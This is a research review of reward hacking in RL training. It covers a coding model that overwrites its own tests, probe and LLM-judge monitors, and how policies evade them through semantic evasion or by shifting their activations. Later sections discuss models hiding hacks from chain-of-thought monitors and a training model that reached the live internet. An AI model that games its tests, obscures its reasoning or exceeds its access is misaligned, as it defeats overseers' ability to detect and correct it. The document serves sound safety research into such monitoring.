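In both studies, the detector scores text using the original model's activations, so a policy cannot lower its score by changing its own activations. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) removed that separation by placing deception probes in the reinforcement learning loop. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues' summary, the policy can then learn obfuscation, keeping the unwanted behaviour but hiding it from the monitor, though strong enough KL regularisation or a large enough weight on the probe's penalty prevents this.

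## Probes and judges in reinforcement learning when a coding model can overwrite its tests

The lie-detector experiments concern what a model tells its user. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a coding model that can replace the tests that decide its reward, a setup closer to the vault example.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Before training, the model solved about 20% of them. An answer earned 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3.0 if it passed the tests. The prompt named the function that runs the tests, and any function with that name in an answer replaced the real one. The model could therefore earn the full 3.5 without solving the problem. It was not told this, and in preliminary experiments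 the untrained model tried to replace the function in only 0.09% of its answers.

Wong and colleagues count an answer as a hack if it passes the model's own tests but fails the real ones. Replacing the function disables all the tests at once, which would leave few of the contradictory measurements that the Redwood probe needs, so the detectors had to be trained on other data.

The probe reads the policy's activations at a middle layer and gives each answer a score from 0 to 1. Wong and colleagues trained it on unrelated examples of deception, flattery and deliberate underperformance, since developers may not know about a loophole in advance. On separate coding answers, it caught 51% of hacks and wrongly flagged 9.6% of other answers. Unlike Cundy and Gleave's detector, it reads the policy's own activations as training changes them.

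The other detector was an LLM judge, a separate language model that reads an answer and scores it for bad behaviour. The standard judge, Qwen3 235B, received a general description of reward hacking that did not mention the loophole. It caught 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of other answers.

Wong and colleagues trained the model for 400 steps with GRPO, the on-policy algorithm from the lie-detector experiments. They ran each setup ten times with different random seeds, which mainly change the order of the problems. They counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers or if the answers degenerated until almost none were correct. Without a detector, all ten runs counted as hacking.

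### How policies evaded the detectors

In the simplest setup, every flagged answer had 3.0 subtracted from its reward, the same amount as the reward for a correct solution. With either detector, the policy still hacked in most runs. Policies trained with the judge were slightly better at the real task than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe were slightly worse.

A policy can evade a probe in two ways. In semantic evasion, the policy exploits errors the probe already made before the policy was trained, by writing hacks whose text the probe scores as innocent. In representation evasion, the policy changes its own activations so that the probe misses text it would otherwise flag. To tell them apart, Wong and colleagues also ran the answers through the original model. If the probe misses a hack there too, the evasion is semantic. They measure representation evasion by "representation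 drift", the difference between the probe's score on the policy's activations and its score on the original model's.

In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and representation evasion began only after hacking had become common. This order makes sense because the probe missed about half of all hacks from the start, so the policy could earn the full reward without altering its activations. Someone who examined only the final model might wrongly conclude that the altered activations had allowed the hacking to start.

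Drift averaged −0.24 in these runs and was concentrated around the layer that the probe read. A second probe that reads a distant layer and is not used in the reward might therefore reveal this kind of evasion. Wong and colleagues note that *The Obfuscation Atlas* had not found representation evasion with an ordinary reward penalty.

Wong and colleagues also used weak KL regularisation, with a β of 0.001, a hundredth of Cundy and Gleave's default. They kept β fixed in all their experiments, so the results do not show how much evasion stronger regularisation would prevent.

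Hacks that fooled the judge were more likely to contain text that made them look legitimate, even though the judge had instructions not to trust explanations in an answer. Several such features became more common under the penalty, but each correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes. In the first three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges not used in training lost 30% to 34% on the same runs, so combining several judges may add less protection than expected from their separate scores.

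### Why the pattern of errors matters more than the error rate

For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. The simulated detectors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving performance.

Suppose a detector catches 67% of hacks, an undetected hack gets a reward of 3.5, and detection subtracts 3. If the detector misses hacks at random, the average reward for a hack is 3.5 − 0.67 × 3 ≈ 1.5, however the policy writes it. But if the missed hacks all share a style, a hack in that style gets 3.5 every time. Training reinforces answers with higher reward, so the policy moves towards that style and the detector catches fewer and fewer hacks. The 67% figure then no longer applies, because it was an average over the mix of hacks the policy wrote before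 training.

Two of the judges, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, both had an accuracy of about 85% before training, but GLM 5.1 was harder to evade. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for policies trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before scoring improved Qwen3 235B's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM 5.1's.

### When hacking pays

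Random errors still matter if there are enough of them. For a simulated detector with 90% accuracy, Wong and colleagues put the expected reward at 0.8 for a hack and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Both figures follow from the rewards, a penalty of 3.0 and the 35% of honest attempts that succeeded around the time hacking took off. With accuracy a and solve rate s:

hack = 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt = 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

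An honest attempt is worth 0.5 + 3 × 0.35 = 1.55 before penalties, and false alarms on 10% of attempts reduce that by 0.3. The other rows below and the break-even point are calculated from the same formulas and are not results from the paper.

| Detector's accuracy | Hack | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.55 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 82.5% | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 |

The two are equal when a = 1 − s/2, which is 82.5% at a solve rate of 35%. (Wong and colleagues' wording suggests that false alarms cost only correct answers their reward. An honest attempt would then be worth about 1.45 and the break-even accuracy would be 74%, but their figure of 1.25 requires false alarms on all honest attempts.)

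The average doesn't reflect the incentive to hack on the hardest problems. On a problem that the policy never solves, an honest attempt receives 0.2 under the 90% detector, while a hack still receives 0.8. In the preliminary experiments, one of the three runs with a simulated 90% detector ended in heavy hacking.

Real detectors miss hacks and raise false alarms at different rates. With a penalty of 3.0, honesty earns more reward on average only if the share of hacks caught exceeds the share of honest answers flagged by more than 1 − s, or 65 percentage points here. The probe's margin was 41 points and the judge's was 64. By this arithmetic, hacking earned more than honesty under both detectors before the policy had learned any evasion, though only slightly more under the judge. The penalty was therefore too small for such inaccurate detectors, which explains part of the failure. It does not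 explain the advantage of random errors, because the simulated 70% detector did at least as well with a margin of only 40 points.

A larger penalty lowers the required margin. With a penalty of 1.5, a hack that the detector always catches still earns 2.0, which is more than an honest attempt earns, and Wong and colleagues found that penalties this small did not reduce hacking at all. With a penalty of 6.0, the required margin falls to about 33 points, which both real detectors exceed.

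Fewer runs hacked when the penalties were large relative to the other rewards. The probe's scores also drifted more with larger penalties, though this correlation was weaker. In the harshest setup, the penalty rose with the probe's score, up to twice the reward for a correct answer. The policy could then gain more reward by lowering the score than by solving problems, and 40% of the runs degenerated into wrong answers that the probe did not flag.

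### Penalties compared with screening

The 2023 proposal was to drop suspicious episodes. Wong and colleagues tested this kind of screening by leaving flagged answers out of the group comparison and giving them no weight in the update. With the probe, screening eliminated representation drift, probably because it removes an incentive that a penalty creates. Under a penalty, an answer just below the cut-off gets 3.0 more reward than a similar one just above it, so the policy learns to lower its probe score. Screening removes the answer above the cut-off from the comparison, so scoring below the cut-off earns no reward by itself.

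Hacking continued, however, because a hack that the probe already missed still earned the full reward. Screening gave no benefit with the judge.

Even when Wong and colleagues used the correct labels to drop every hack, four of the ten runs still ended in hacking. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem did not count as hacks, so they stayed in training with a high reward, and the policy learned to replace the tests. The vault data had similar mixed cases, which Roger and colleagues left out of their scores. A detector for the Redwood loop would need to flag tampering even when the outcome is good.

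The project's preliminary results, from December 2025, favoured penalties. With correct labels, hacking stayed near zero under penalties but rose to 0.9% under screening. A probe penalty prevented hacking in all three runs, although screening harmed performance slightly less at the same accuracy. Those runs lasted 200 steps, and the probe had been trained on hacks from the same kind of task. After longer training with a less well-matched probe, Wong and colleagues now recommend using probes for screening, with a low cut-off that also removes many attempted hacks.

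### Better-matched probes and easier problems

To test how much the probe's training data matters, Wong and colleagues trained another one on the outputs of three runs that had already hacked. When they repeated those three runs with the new probe as a penalty, neither hacking nor drift occurred. On seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but drift reached −0.32, as much as with the original probe. Full protection therefore required a complete hacking run with the same seed, which would probably take too much compute for large-scale training.

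One run with the original probe and a very low cut-off produced no hacks, but it left the probe less able to detect them. The probe initially flagged about 60% of the answers, all of them wrongly, and the policy's activations gradually changed until almost no answers triggered it. When Wong and colleagues then tested the probe on stored hacks, it caught 48% of them, down from 89% before the run. The false alarms had weakened the detector against hacks that might come later, although Roger and colleagues had regarded false alarms as the less serious mistake.

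Making the problems easier reduced hacking with or without a detector. Raising the policy's starting solve rate from 20% to 49% cut the share of unmonitored runs that hacked from 100% to 60%, and hacking started about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training made little difference, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking. Under GRPO, a hack gains little when many honest answers to the same problem already earn a reward of 3.5.

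### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to two other tasks. They lowered the cut-offs and replaced hard problems with easier ones. They also used a stronger judge or, with probes, screening.

In the medical task, an answer earned 1.0 for agreeing with a physician and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. The redesigned probe and judge reduced agreement with wrong suggestions by 22 and 23 percentage points, respectively, compared with unmonitored training. Both brought it down to the level of runs without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance.

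In the biography task, a reward that overvalued detail led the policy to invent facts. The redesigned judge reduced hacking by 86 points, but the redesigned probe reduced it by only 9. The probe caught 68% of hacks in testing but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. The judge was less successful than the 86-point drop suggests, because an answer counted as a hack only if it was very detailed and less than 20% of its claims were correct. With the judge, 32% of claims were correct, compared with 49% in runs without the loophole.

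An earlier abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reported that hacking on these two tasks fell from 70–100% to zero. The later version claims only that some interventions reduced it to the level before training. To set the cut-offs on both tasks, the researchers also used labelled examples of the hack, which developers would not have for an unknown loophole. All the results come from one small model, which trained without written reasoning on loopholes that the researchers planted and could check. Larger models may find subtler ways to evade a detector.

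### Penalizing a model's written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives a detector more to read. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o monitored a frontier OpenAI model during training and was much better at detecting reward hacking when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions and outputs. But according to Wong and colleagues' summary of that work, penalizing the thoughts can make the model stop writing about the hacking while it continues to hack.

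A chain of thought, like a probe, is most informative when training puts no direct pressure on it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that unsupervised reasoning may still reveal an intention to misbehave after training has taught the model not to show it in its outputs.

Leaving the chain of thought unpenalized may not be enough to keep it monitorable. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on rewards that contradicted their instructions, with no detector in training. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the models were rewarded only for exceeding it. They wrote up to three times the allowed length, while their chains of thought were mostly about staying within the limit. Across three tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged an average of 18% of the hacks.

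These rewards were cruder than most real loopholes. The coding one rewarded only programs that passed some tests and failed others. The contradiction itself does not seem to have caused the low monitoring scores, though, because removing the word limit from the prompt left the average score about as low. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales does not appear to make reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor. That is reassuring about typical training, but Yan and Hewitt's result concerns cases where the reward is wrong, which a monitor needs to catch.

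Their remedy makes hacking easier to detect but does little to prevent it. They use a second language model to infer from past answers what the reward actually favors, then train the policy to mention this in its reasoning. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%, but it also raised more false alarms on correctly trained models. The hacking rate fell only from 87% to 79%.

### What laboratories do

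MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that models that learn to hack in production reinforcement learning can become misaligned more broadly. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable, reduced this broader misalignment. On the LeetCode task, where the aim was to stop the hack itself, the same technique worked only partially and very inconsistently in the preliminary experiments.

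Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward has proved difficult. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The same error went unnoticed in the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier error had already affected Opus 4.6.

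In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company also checks, during training and before deployment, how well monitors can read a model's behaviour.

OpenAI uses its detectors as an alarm during training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes activation probes on all frontier reinforcement learning runs, and models that then review the reasoning and tool use and alert human responders. When a model in training reached the live internet in September 2026, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.
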